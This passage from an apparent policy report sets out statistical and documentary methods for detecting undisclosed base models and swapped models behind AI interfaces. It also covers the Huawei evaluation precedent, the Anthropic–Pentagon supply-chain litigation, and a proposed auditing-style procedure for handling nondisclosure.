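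More prompts can make this problem worse because the test also picks up similarities unrelated to ancestry. On the more varied collection, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of derived models it found from 56% to 77%, but lowered the share of its flags that were correct from 95% to 92%. The choice of controls matters far more. With only four controls picked at random from that collection, fewer than 10% of flags were correct. Larkfield's reviewers should therefore include plenty of other coding models among their controls.

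*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) gets more evidence from each query by using multiple-choice questions that the suspected base model answers wrongly. The base must choose the same wrong answer even when the options are reordered, and unrelated models must rarely choose it. Shared mistakes are much better evidence that two models are related than shared correct answers, which unrelated models can also give.

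In one example, a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the base model on 39 of 40 such questions, while an unrelated model did so on 10. On 40 random questions, the fine-tuned version matched the base model on 32 and the unrelated model matched it on 21.

Stemma's score is the share of the base's answers that the product repeats, and it has no exact p-value. At a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, the test detected 87.8% of the related pairs in a set of 770. In a second set of 1,260 pairs, which varied how the models were deployed, it detected 93.5%. These are strong results for a test that needs only text from the product. But 1% of 770 is fewer than eight pairs, so the false positive rate is a rough estimate and could be higher for kinds of products that were not in the set.

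### Traces of the training order

A model tends to memorize text from late in its training better than text from early on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this tendency to test whether one model derives from another.

Reviewers measure the probability the product assigns to each of the base model's training examples, then calculate the rank correlation between these probabilities and the order in which the base was trained on the examples. The null hypothesis is that the product is independent of the base's training run. If the base's developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model can assign higher probabilities to later examples only by chance, even if it was trained on the same texts. Similar training data therefore can't cause false positives in this test, although it can when reviewers compare the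 models' answers.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was at most about 10^−8 in all but six cases. They also found an error in the public documentation of one Pythia model. It was listed as trained on a dataset without duplicates, but what it had memorized matched the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of about 10^−60. Many researchers had used the model, and nothing suggests that the error was deliberate.

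The correlation is usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so reviewers need many queries to detect it. If an interface returns only text, they must estimate the probabilities from the replies. Kuditipudi and colleagues did this for OLMo-7B with one reply per example and got a p-value of 0.00016, but they used 3 million examples.

A greater obstacle is that the base model's developer has to supply its training data in the order it was used, which many developers would refuse to do. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only a part that is safe to share, such as the Wikipedia articles. A developer that suspects someone of using its model without permission would have good reason to disclose this.

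### Which model an interface serves

A company may name a model correctly and then serve customers something else. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this. Reviewers send the same prompts to the interface and to a reference copy of the model, and collect several replies from each. The null hypothesis is that both produce the same replies with the same probabilities. The statistic is

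*D* = *S*(reference, reference) + *S*(interface, interface) − 2*S*(reference, interface),

where *S* is the average number of positions at which two replies to the same prompt contain the same token. If the interface serves the reference model, replies from different sources resemble each other as much as replies from the same source, and *D* is close to zero.

Gao and colleagues altered the model by compressing its weights or adding a hidden watermark to its text. The test's median detection rate for these changes was 77.4%, at a 5% false positive rate and with about 10 replies per prompt. They then tested 31 commercial interfaces to Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 each, and flagged 11. If all 31 had served the unaltered models, the test would normally have flagged one or two by mistake, so most of the 11 differences were probably real. But a difference doesn't prove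 that the host swapped the model, because the host may have compressed the right model or set it up badly.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes the wider problem that a provider might, deliberately or by mistake, deliver an 8-billion-parameter model to customers who paid for a 70-billion-parameter one. Swaps within a model family are among the harder ones to catch. Using a version of the test that compares characters instead of tokens, Gao and colleagues detected every swap between families but only 75% of those between the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3.1.

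The same test works without a copy of the weights if the model's maker offers an official interface for comparison. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies it to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. At one of them, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini answered differently from the official versions on two benchmarks. A second method, which identifies a model from its replies, also indicated a mismatch. The paper warns that passing the test doesn't certify a model, since the test covers only the replies that reviewers collected.

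A provider could also send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this case, as well as false alarms caused by honest hosts using different settings. A hidden instruction or a higher temperature (which makes replies more random) changes the whole batch of replies together, while a substitute model produces individual replies that would be unlikely from the named model at any temperature.

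API-TAIL therefore uses a broader null hypothesis, that the host serves the named model under some legitimate settings, and looks for these odd replies. Its evaluation used 143,955 replies and included 26 legitimate interfaces to recent models of 27 and 31 billion parameters. When other tests allowed for the same range of legitimate settings, they had no power to detect a 10% substitution from 200 requests, since about 180 of the replies would be genuine. Reviewers who suspect partial substitution should also ask for the router's logs.

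### False alarms when there are many suspects

How much to trust a flag depends on how many base models the reviewers tested for. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of products like Larkfield's have an undisclosed base model, and that a test catches 85% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models.

Among 10,000 such products, 500 have an undisclosed base and 9,500 do not. Suppose reviewers test each product against one suspected base, and they suspect the right base for all 500. They will correctly flag 425 products and wrongly flag 95. The probability that a flagged product has an undisclosed base is therefore 425/520, or about 82%.

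Now suppose the reviewers have no particular suspect and compare each product with 50 candidates. If the errors are independent, a product with no undisclosed base has a 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, chance of being falsely flagged at least once. That produces about 3,750 false alarms and about 450 correct flags. The probability that a flagged product has an undisclosed base therefore drops to about 11%, although the test is as good as before.

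The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the false positive rate that reviewers will accept overall by the number of comparisons. To keep the overall rate at 1% with 50 candidates, each comparison may flag only 0.02% of unrelated models. That requires a higher threshold, so the test misses more related models. The table shows this effect, assuming that scores for related and unrelated models both follow bell curves of equal width.

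| Comparison | False positive rate per base | True bases caught | Innocent products flagged | Probability that a flagged product has an undisclosed base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One suspected base | 1% | 85% | 1% | 82% |
| 50 candidates, no correction | 1% | 85% | 39% | 11% |
| 50 candidates, total held to 5% | 0.1% | 61% | 5% | 40% |
| 50 candidates, total held to 1% | 0.02% | 43% | 1% | 70% |

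The strictest correction makes flags fairly reliable again but halves the detection rate. Reviewers can do better by screening all 50 candidates at the original threshold and then checking each flagged base with a second test. If the second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent, the two tests together detect about 72% of true bases, and a product flagged by both tests has about an 88% chance of having an undisclosed base.

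The second test should rely on different evidence from the first, such as weights or training order. Repeating the first test with new prompts would reproduce many of its false flags, because two models that learned from similar data will still resemble each other on the new prompts. The correction also weakens the results of tests on weights or training order very little, because a p-value of 10^−8 multiplied by 50 is still tiny.

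Two of the papers include their own safeguards. Nikolić and colleagues use the Holm-Bonferroni method, a slightly less severe correction. They first find the model closest to the product and stop if it is a control. Otherwise they compare that model with all the others and sort the p-values. With 50 comparisons and a total error rate of 5%, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/50, the next below 0.05/49, and so on.

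In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) allow for a product with several ancestors. Their null hypothesis is that all the candidates are equally close to the product. If one is significantly closer than the rest, they move it to a list of likely ancestors and repeat the test on the remaining candidates until none stands out. In trials with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list contained both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 names.

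Given enough prompts, this method guarantees that the list will rarely leave out a true ancestor. It offers less assurance that the list will exclude unrelated models, since two unrelated candidates are seldom exactly equally close to a product. Qiu and colleagues describe such lists as a way to screen candidates before a more demanding check, and reviewers should use them that way.

### What the tests miss

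None of these tests can reliably identify a teacher model. Zhu and colleagues define a student model trained from its own random initial weights as independent of its teacher. Comparing the product's answers with another model's may reveal a resemblance, but it can't show whether the product was built from that model's weights, trained on its answers, or trained on many of the same web pages.

Kuditipudi and colleagues offer a partial solution for reviewers who have the training examples and suspect a particular teacher. Only someone who can retrain the teacher, such as its developer, can run the test. They repeat the end of the teacher's training with the data in a different order, then check whether the examples are more probable under the original model than under the retrained copies. With 640 tokens of text from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the median p-value was about 0.001, but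 in a quarter of trials it was 0.06 or higher.

Data of unknown origin is even harder to check, because reviewers have nothing to compare it with. If a contractor used a chatbot to generate training examples and nobody recorded this, reviewers are more likely to find evidence of it in the contractor's bills or account history than in the finished weights.

A comparison also works only for bases in the reviewers' collection. If the collection contains 60% of the bases developers might plausibly use, a test that catches 85% of those will catch only about 51% of all undisclosed bases. Private models are especially likely to be missing, so a clean result should always come with the list of models the reviewers tried.

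Most of the published error rates come from small models. Nikolić and colleagues tested models with up to 4 billion parameters, and Qiu and colleagues tested models with up to 3 billion. Kimi K2.5 has more than a trillion, and Cursor says the further training that turned it into Composer 2 went far beyond ordinary fine-tuning. A test that has worked well on lightly altered small models may miss a large model that has been heavily retrained.

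Reviewers can reduce this uncertainty by first trying the test on large models whose ancestry they know. They can also ask the developer for the earliest saved copy of its model, since a copy from the first day of further training should still closely resemble its base. If the developer says it kept no early copies, the reviewers should note this and look for the base in the training logs. Most of these methods assume that nobody is trying to defeat them, so a clean result is weaker evidence when a developer had a strong reason to hide a component.

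### The Huawei precedent

Even a perfect test of one model reveals nothing about a different model that customers use. British officials faced the same difficulty with telephone networks. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, in Banbury, Oxfordshire, examined the equipment that British networks used from the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei indirectly owned the centre, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021). The Oversight Board, a government-led body, reported each year on how much assurance the centre could give.

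The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded in its *2016 Annual Report* that the centre had met its obligations to provide assurance that any risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". In its *2018 Annual Report*, the Board said it could provide "only limited assurance".

One of the main reasons was that the centre could inspect Huawei's source code but could not routinely show that the equipment was running it. Programmers write source code, and a process called a build turns it into a binary, the file that a machine runs. The same source can produce slightly different binaries if, for example, the build tools change. Unless a build is repeatable, an inspector who finds a difference can't easily tell whether it is harmless or comes from altered code.

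The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, wanted every Huawei product in Britain to have repeatable builds, so that the evaluation centre could build a binary from the source code it held and compare it with the one installed in the networks. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* quotes this aim and also reports that Huawei had too little control over security-critical software from other companies. Some of that software was due to lose long-term support in 2020.

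The inspections were still useful. Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware* quotes the Board as saying that they continued to find "a significant number of point vulnerabilities". But finding faults in the source code did not show what else might be in the installed software.

The Board again gave only limited assurance in 2019. Li and Soo reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the Board had ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause of the defects. In 2020, according to Converge Digest, the Board had seen nothing to make it confident that Huawei could complete its plan to fix the underlying problems. Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear* reports that in 2021 the Board noted considerable progress in some areas but "no overall improvement" in software engineering and security over three years.

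Limited assurance meant that the inspectors, even with the source code and years of work, could not rule out that Huawei had installed different software from the code it showed them. It did not mean that Huawei had done so, because poor engineering was enough to cause the problem. Similarly, a version that reviewers of AI systems can't trace isn't necessarily evidence of bad faith.

### Matching the reviewed model to the deployed one

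An AI reviewer faces a similar gap between the model in the test room and the one on the servers. Repeatable builds won't close it, because training a frontier model again would cost a fortune, and small differences in the calculations would probably produce different weights anyway. Reviewers have to match the stored files instead. At Larkfield, they could do so as follows:

1. Calculate a digital fingerprint of every file they test, including the classifiers, and record the router's rules, the hidden instructions and the settings.
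2. Choose some of the servers that handle customers' requests at random, without notice, and watch Larkfield's staff calculate the fingerprints there.
3. Send the same prompts to the reviewed copy and, through ordinary customer accounts, to the public product, then run an equality test on the replies.
4. Repeat the checks after each release and on a few random dates in between.

Each check makes up for a weakness in another. Matching fingerprints show that the right files are on a server, but not that every request goes to them. An equality test covers what customers actually receive, but it may miss a small change or a rare substitution. The dates are random because Larkfield could pass a scheduled check and switch models the following week. A valid signature wouldn't show which files the servers are using.

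If Larkfield rents its servers from a hosting company, the reviewers need that company's permission too, so they should ask for it in the access agreement. Without that permission, they can compare only replies and should say that their conclusions apply to the copy they examined.

### Combining the evidence

A statistical test is only one source of evidence about a base model. Developers also have training logs, invoices for computing power and staff who remember what happened.

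| Evidence | What it can add | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical tests | A link to a base that nobody mentioned | False flags, or a base missing from the collection |
| Training logs | The file from which training began, and each later stage | Missing entries, or logs that somebody edited later |
| Invoices for computing power | Whether the developer bought enough to do the training it describes | The developer may own machines or use a partner's |
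| Staff interviews | Where to look, and why records disagree | Staff may repeat an honest mistake or fear for their jobs |
| Attestations | Someone who answers for the claim | The person who signs may not know the truth |

Invoices provide a check that doesn't depend on comparing models. Suppose Larkfield says it trained a 32-billion-parameter model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens. At an estimated six operations per parameter per token, that takes about 2.9 × 10^24 operations. Its invoices show 1,000 processors for 30 days, which at an average of 4 × 10^14 operations per second each comes to about 1.0 × 10^24 operations. The invoices account for only 36% of the computation needed. Larkfield may have used other machines, or it may have started from someone else's model.

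Reviewers can combine such findings by multiplying odds. In the invented example, the odds of an undisclosed base are 5 to 95 before any test. A flag is 85 times as likely if the suspected base is the true one, which raises the odds to about 4.5 to 1. If the reviewers judge that a shortfall like Larkfield's is five times as likely with an undisclosed base, the odds become about 22 to 1, a probability of 96%. If the flag had come from the uncorrected search of 50 candidates, the same shortfall would raise the probability from 11% to only 38%.

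Reviewers may multiply the odds from two pieces of evidence only if the two could be wrong for different reasons. Three engineers who all read the same mistaken document count as one source. An invoice that reviewers get directly from the cloud company is stronger evidence than a copy from Larkfield, and a log generated automatically during training is stronger than a summary prepared for the review. An attestation from Larkfield shouldn't change the odds much, since a developer that honestly believed a false list would sign it too.

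Reviewers should accept the declared base model only if it is supported by a test or record that could have exposed an error, the people who wrote the list did not control that evidence, and no conflict remains unexplained. They should report an undisclosed base as established only if at least two kinds of evidence with different weaknesses point to the same model, and one of them is a corrected statistical test or an original training record. In every other case, they should report the base as unresolved and name the evidence that would settle the question.

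## Deciding what follows when a component was not disclosed

Once reviewers have strong evidence that an inventory omits or misdescribes an AI component, someone has to decide what should happen to the developer and its product. None of the laws, contracts and evaluators' standards described so far includes a written procedure for this, so this section proposes one. It draws on European enforcement law, American rules for excluding risky suppliers, and financial auditing.

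### Existing powers in Europe and the United States

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider of a general-purpose model to meet its documentation duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments then, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

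Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores these measures, even though the Act calls them requests. It can also fine a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal demand. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to €15 million, and one with €10 billion up to €300 million. The Commission may fine only intentional or negligent breaches, and it must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

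American officials can exclude suppliers under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. An interagency council can recommend that the government stop buying a product or remove it from existing systems. The Secretaries of Homeland Security and Defense and the Director of National Intelligence can then issue the order for the agencies they cover. Section 4713 of the federal procurement code also lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from that agency's purchases.

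Both routes normally require officials to notify the supplier and give it 30 days to argue against exclusion. Section 4713 also requires a written finding that exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. If the agency head finds an urgent national security interest, the agency can act first and complete the other steps later. The supplier has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit to review the decision.

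### What two courts required of the Pentagon

In 2026, the Pentagon (now called the Department of War by the government) used these powers against Anthropic after the company refused to let it use Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The case led two courts to examine how officials must decide whether to exclude an AI supplier. It did not involve a hidden component, since Anthropic was open about its restrictions.

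Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and a different court reviews each. Anthropic (2026) said in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that it received notice on 4 March but not the determination until 19 March.

| Question | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct does the statute cover? | An "adversary" (Section 3252) | "Any person" (Section 4713) |
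| Does it require hostile conduct? | Yes, such as covert sabotage | No |
| Must officials hear the supplier first? | Yes, unless they show a specific need for urgency | Not in this case, because a hearing afterwards was enough |
| Had the Pentagon justified rejecting milder measures? | No, it had only asserted that none were available | Yes |
| Did the skipped steps matter? | Yes, because they might have affected the decision | No, because they would not have changed it |
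| Result | Designation struck down | Exclusion upheld |

The California case shows how a hearing can prevent a mistake. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon's whole rationale was in a four-page memo. The memo's main concern was that Anthropic would disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot access or alter a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version first. A written reply in March could have cleared this up. The government later dropped the claim.

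Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote the memo, was also negotiating the disputed contract with Anthropic. The Pentagon's regulations assigned the risk assessment to a different official, the Under Secretary for Intelligence.

The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition of a supply-chain risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Under this reading, Anthropic "manipulated" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The majority also accepted that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow review of every system that used Claude, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

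Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law to target deliberate, deceptive subversion. CCIA, a technology trade group, shares her concern. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticises the ruling for creating uncertainty for companies that want to work with the military. The law firm's analysis in National Law Review warns that even a software supplier that can cut off customers who don't pay could now count as a risk.

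The California court permanently blocked the designation, but the ban under Section 4713 remains in force for Defense Department work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court's record made a rehearing likely.

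Neither court ruled on private reviewers, and these constitutional duties generally do not bind them. The California requirements are still the better model for a review. They would usually add only a few weeks and would have exposed the central error in the Pentagon's memo.

### A proposed procedure

The developer and the reviewers should write this procedure into their access agreement before work starts. A panel of three people decides. The reviewers who found the problem present the evidence but do not vote, and nobody on the panel may have a commercial dispute with the developer.

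1. **Preserve the evidence.** On the day of the discovery, the reviewers save the test results, files and fingerprints, and a colleague confirms the copies. They try to obtain records that outsiders hold, such as a contractor's invoices, before the developer knows what they are looking for.
2. **Notify the developer in confidence.** Within two days, the reviewers tell the developer which entry appears to be wrong, what evidence they have, which duty it may have broken and what the consequences could be. They keep any informant's identity out of the notice, and they require the developer to keep all related records.
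3. **Allow a timed reply.** The developer has 14 days, with one extension of seven days if it needs records from a supplier. Silence does not prove the allegation, so the panel must still weigh the evidence.
4. **Decide whether the developer owed disclosure.** The panel identifies who was entitled to the information and which law, contract or promise entitled them to it.
5. **Decide whether the component is material.** The panel writes down which tests or conclusions could have been different if the reviewers had known about it.
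6. **Choose a consequence.** The panel chooses the mildest one that deals with the problem and explains why anything milder would fail. It has 14 days from the reply to complete steps 4 to 6.
7. **Record dissent.** A member who disagrees writes down why, and the panel keeps this with its decision. Anthropic's petition for a rehearing cites Judge Henderson's dissent, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.
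8. **Allow an appeal.** The developer has 14 days to appeal to people who took no part in the decision, and they have 21 days to rule. It may argue that the panel got a fact wrong, skipped a step or chose too severe a consequence. Safety restrictions stay in force in the meantime.
9. **Check compliance.** The reviewers confirm that the developer has done what the panel required, and check again three months later without warning.

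At step 4, for example, the panel might find that the access agreement required Larkfield to tell its reviewers the name of a teacher model, but that Larkfield had no duty to tell its customers. If nobody was entitled to the information, the panel closes the case, and the reviewers can ask for a broader agreement next time.

### Ignorance, carelessness and concealment

A component may be missing from the list because of honest ignorance, carelessness or deliberate concealment. The developer was honestly ignorant if it did not know about the component and reasonable checks would not have revealed it. It was careless if somebody in the company knew, or if an ordinary check would have revealed it. It concealed the component if somebody knew and deliberately kept it off the list.

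| Explanation | Evidence that supports it | How that evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Honest ignorance | The developer asked its supplier the right question and received a false answer in writing | The developer may have had other signs that the answer was false |
| Careless omission | Internal logs name the component, and the developer gave the reviewers those logs | Someone may have counted on the reviewers not reading them |
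| Concealment | Somebody renamed files, deleted records or changed a correct entry before the review | Engineers rename and delete files for ordinary reasons too |

The timing and purpose of a change are often the best evidence of whether an omission was deliberate. It means little if a base model's name disappeared when an engineer renamed a thousand files during a routine clean-up, but if a manager changed only that name two days before the reviewers arrived, the panel should ask why. The panel should also compare the component lists that the developer gave to different people. A developer that named the base model to its hosting company but not to its reviewers cannot plausibly claim that it did not know about the model.

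The panel should assume carelessness or ignorance until the evidence shows otherwise. It should find concealment only if a document or witness shows what somebody knew, and only after giving the developer a chance to respond to that evidence. A positive statistical test can show that a component is present, subject to the test's error rate, but it cannot show what anybody intended.

A company can also avoid asking questions so it can later claim ignorance. If its contractor delivered 50,000 polished training examples in a weekend, a reasonable manager would have asked whether people had written them. The panel should treat a failure to ask as carelessness, unless someone gave an instruction not to ask, which it should treat as concealment.

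The legal consequences of nondisclosure depend on fault more under some laws than others. The European Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently. California's SB 53 bars false statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those made reasonably and in good faith. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of Section 4713, by contrast, a U.S. agency could exclude a supplier because of what a component can do, even if the supplier honestly did not know about it.

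### When a component is material

A component is material if knowing about it could have changed the reviewers' tests or conclusion. The definition uses "could" because reviewers cannot know what they would have found in a test they never ran, and a developer should not benefit from that uncertainty.

Suppose Larkfield's inventory gives the wrong version number for a tool that displays the time. The reviewers would have run the same tests anyway, so the error is immaterial and Larkfield only has to correct it. If Larkfield omits a classifier that screens requests in Spanish, the reviewers might have added Spanish-language tests, so the omission is material. An omitted base model will nearly always be material, because the product may have inherited its faults.

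Materiality also depends on who uses the product. The Pentagon bars contractors from using Anthropic's products in performing its contracts, and many have been asked to certify that they do not. A contractor could certify this in good faith while using a tool that sends some requests to Claude without disclosing it. Most of the tool's customers might not mind, but the contractor could be in breach of contract.

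Several small omissions can be material together, even if each is harmless. If reviewers check 40 entries in an inventory and find nine minor mistakes, they have good reason to doubt the entries they have not checked.

### How auditors report a problem

Financial auditors use a set of standard opinions to show how far a problem affects their conclusions. If a company's accounts are sound, the auditor gives an unmodified opinion. International Standard on Auditing 705 sets out three kinds of modified opinion for other cases. The auditor chooses between them based on whether the accounts are wrong or the auditor lacked evidence, and on how far the effects spread. CPA Ireland, a professional body for accountants, explains in its summary of the standard that an immaterial problem requires no modification.

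- A **qualified opinion** means that the accounts are sound except for a particular matter. Auditors use it when a problem is material but limited, whether they found an error or could not get enough evidence.
- An **adverse opinion** means that the auditor has enough evidence to conclude that the accounts as a whole are wrong.
- A **disclaimer of opinion** means that the auditor could not get enough evidence to reach a conclusion, and the missing evidence could affect the accounts as a whole.

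Under IRBA's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, an effect is "pervasive" if, in the auditor's judgement, it extends beyond specific items in the accounts, is confined to specific items but represents a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concerns a disclosure that is fundamental to readers' understanding. The Irish edition, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), uses the same definition.

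All three tests suit AI components. A base model affects every answer, so its effects are not limited to one part of the product. A classifier is a single part, but it may handle most requests. A hosting company's name and country may be fundamental for a hospital that must know where its patients' data goes. The following table adapts the auditors' scheme, which the AUASB, the Australian standards board, sets out in a similar grid.

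| What the reviewers found | The effect is limited | The effect is pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The inventory is wrong | **Qualified.** Example: it names the wrong supplier for an optional search tool | **Adverse.** Example: it says Larkfield trained its own base model, but the model came from another company |
| The reviewers could not check it | **Qualified.** Example: they had no records for one of 12 data sources | **Disclaimer.** Example: they had neither the weights nor any training records |

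Reviewers should give separate opinions on the inventory and on safety. If the inventory names the wrong base model, they should give it an adverse opinion even if the product passes every safety test.

Auditors normally ask a company to correct an error before they sign their opinion, and if the company does, they need not modify the opinion because of that error. Reviewers should treat an error in a component inventory the same way, although correcting the inventory does not fix tests they designed around the wrong list.

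A developer might withhold records to get a disclaimer instead of an adverse opinion. Financial auditors face this problem too. If managers impose a restriction that could have pervasive effects and refuse to lift it, the standard requires the auditor to resign where that is practicable and legal, and otherwise to disclaim. AI reviewers should instead stay, disclaim, and name the developer's refusal as the reason. Customers should treat such a disclaimer as a failed review.

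The scheme only partly suits AI. Accountants can compare a €2 million error with a €30 million profit, but reviewers have no common unit for comparing an undisclosed teacher model with an undisclosed router. Two competent panels may disagree about whether an omission is pervasive, so each should explain its reasoning.

### Possible consequences

Reviewers can modify their opinion without permission, but they need a contract or a public authority to impose almost any other consequence. The table lists the consequences from mildest to most severe.

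| Consequence | When it fits | Who can impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected record | Any error in information that the developer owed | The panel, if the agreement says so, or the Commission for documents that EU law requires |
| Repeated tests | The component could have changed the tests | The panel, if the agreement gives reviewers further access, or the AI Office in an evaluation under Article 92 |
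| Restricted use | The danger affects certain users or functions | The developer, customers within their own systems, the panel if the agreement allows it, or the Commission |
| Withheld or adverse opinion | The reviewers cannot support the developer's claim, or know it to be false | The reviewers |
| Referral to a regulator | The developer may have broken the law | The reviewers, if their confidentiality terms allow it |
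| Withdrawal | Nothing milder would control a serious danger | The developer, the Commission in the EU, or a US agency within its own systems and contracts |

A panel may combine several of these responses. Repeated tests usually accompany a corrected record, because listing a component does not show whether it is safe. The severity of the response should depend mainly on the remaining danger. Fault matters more when the panel is deciding whether to issue an adverse statement about the developer's honesty or make a referral. For example, a developer may have to withdraw a dangerous product even if it honestly did not know about the component. A developer that concealed a harmless component may deserve a referral without having to restrict anything.

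The access agreement should let reviewers refer any suspected breach of the law to regulators and send the supporting evidence in confidence. If a confidentiality agreement forbade reviewers to speak to regulators, a developer could conceal a component and then prevent them from reporting it.

### Binding and advisory decisions

Most outside reviewers in frontier AI can only give advice. OpenAI, for example, rejected about half of METR's recommendations on its gpt-oss tests. Advisory panels can work quickly and need no legal powers, and developers are more likely to invite reviewers who cannot shut down their products. Customers and insurers may still act on the advice.

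Advice is weakest against a developer that concealed something, since a company willing to deceive its reviewers will probably also ignore them. A binding decision would solve this, but a mistaken one could cost a company a great deal of money. The panel would therefore need more evidence, better legal protection and a fuller appeal process, and its members might hesitate to find fault at all.

A developer can reasonably agree in advance that, if a component was not disclosed, it will correct its inventory, allow repeated tests and restrict a dangerous function for up to 30 days. These measures cost little or are temporary, and a court could enforce the agreement like any other contract term. Public authorities should keep the power to impose fines and compel withdrawal, because the developer can challenge their decisions in court.

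### Acting before the developer replies

Hearing the developer first reduces mistakes, but a dangerous product may harm people during the delay. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic's request to suspend the company's exclusion. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

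An official who claims urgency should have to act as if the matter is urgent. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and the day after completing the designation, Michael emailed the company to say that they were "very close" to a new contract. It is hard to see why the Pentagon could not have waited 30 days for a reply, although banning new uses at once can make sense even when removing old ones takes months.

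A panel should suspend a use before the full reply only if three conditions hold:

- The component could plausibly cause serious harm within the 14 days that the developer has to reply.
- The harm would be difficult to reverse.
- The suspension covers only the dangerous function, where the developer can separate it from the rest.

Even then, the developer should have 24 hours to point out an obvious mistake. The suspension should end when the panel decides the case or after 30 days, whichever comes first. An undisclosed base model would not usually justify suspension by itself, but it would if the model had a publicly documented backdoor that exposes customers' passwords.

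### Penalties and self-reporting

Harsh penalties may discourage developers from disclosing anything. A company that discovers a forgotten teacher model in its records can report it and face punishment, or say nothing and hope nobody notices. Employees may stop keeping detailed records because a missing entry is safer than an embarrassing one. Contractors may lie to their clients for the same reason.

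Simple arithmetic shows when this objection is right. Suppose reviewers have a probability *q* of discovering an omission, and the developer pays a penalty *P* if they discover it or *R* if it reports the omission itself. A developer that cares only about money will report if *R* < *qP*. If *P* is €10 million and *q* is 40%, hiding the omission costs €4 million on average. Without leniency, reporting costs the full €10 million, so the developer hides it. Doubling the penalty doesn't change this, because hiding then costs €8 million on average and reporting costs €20 million.

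If reporting costs only €2 million, the developer is better off reporting under either penalty. Severe penalties therefore need not discourage honest reporting if the developer pays much less when it comes forward. Higher penalties also give it more reason to avoid the omission.

Other fields also treat people more leniently when they report their own violations. In competition law, the first member of a cartel to confess can escape a fine altogether. American pilots who break a flight rule by accident can usually avoid a penalty if they report it to a NASA safety programme within 10 days, provided they committed no crime and have no recent violations.

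AI developers should receive leniency under similar conditions. The developer must report the component within 10 days of learning about it and before anyone else has raised it. It must also hand over the relevant records and explain how the error happened. In return, the panel would record that the developer came forward and would not refer a careless omission to a regulator unless the law required it. A developer that reports its own concealment should receive less leniency. Otherwise, companies might hide components until discovery seemed likely and then confess.

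Leniency for a developer that admits to an undisclosed component should reduce the punishment, not the safety measures. The developer must still correct the record and accept repeated tests, because admitting to a dangerous component does not make it safer.

The panel also cannot promise leniency on behalf of a government. The European Commission must consider the gravity and duration of a breach when it sets a fine, so a prompt report may help. Section 4713 contains no such assurance. If motive is irrelevant, as the D.C. Circuit held, an American agency could use a supplier's own honest report as grounds to exclude it. Congress or the agencies could fix this by promising to hear self-reporting suppliers first and to consider milder measures.

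### An authorised base model that nobody named

In February 2027, three months after a supplier licensed a base model to Larkfield, reviewers are examining Larkfield's coding assistant. The inventory lists the base model as "Larkfield internal". A comparison of answers suggests it is the supplier's model, and a comparison of weights confirms this on 1 March. The reviewers save both results and, on 3 March, notify Larkfield, which has until 17 March to reply.

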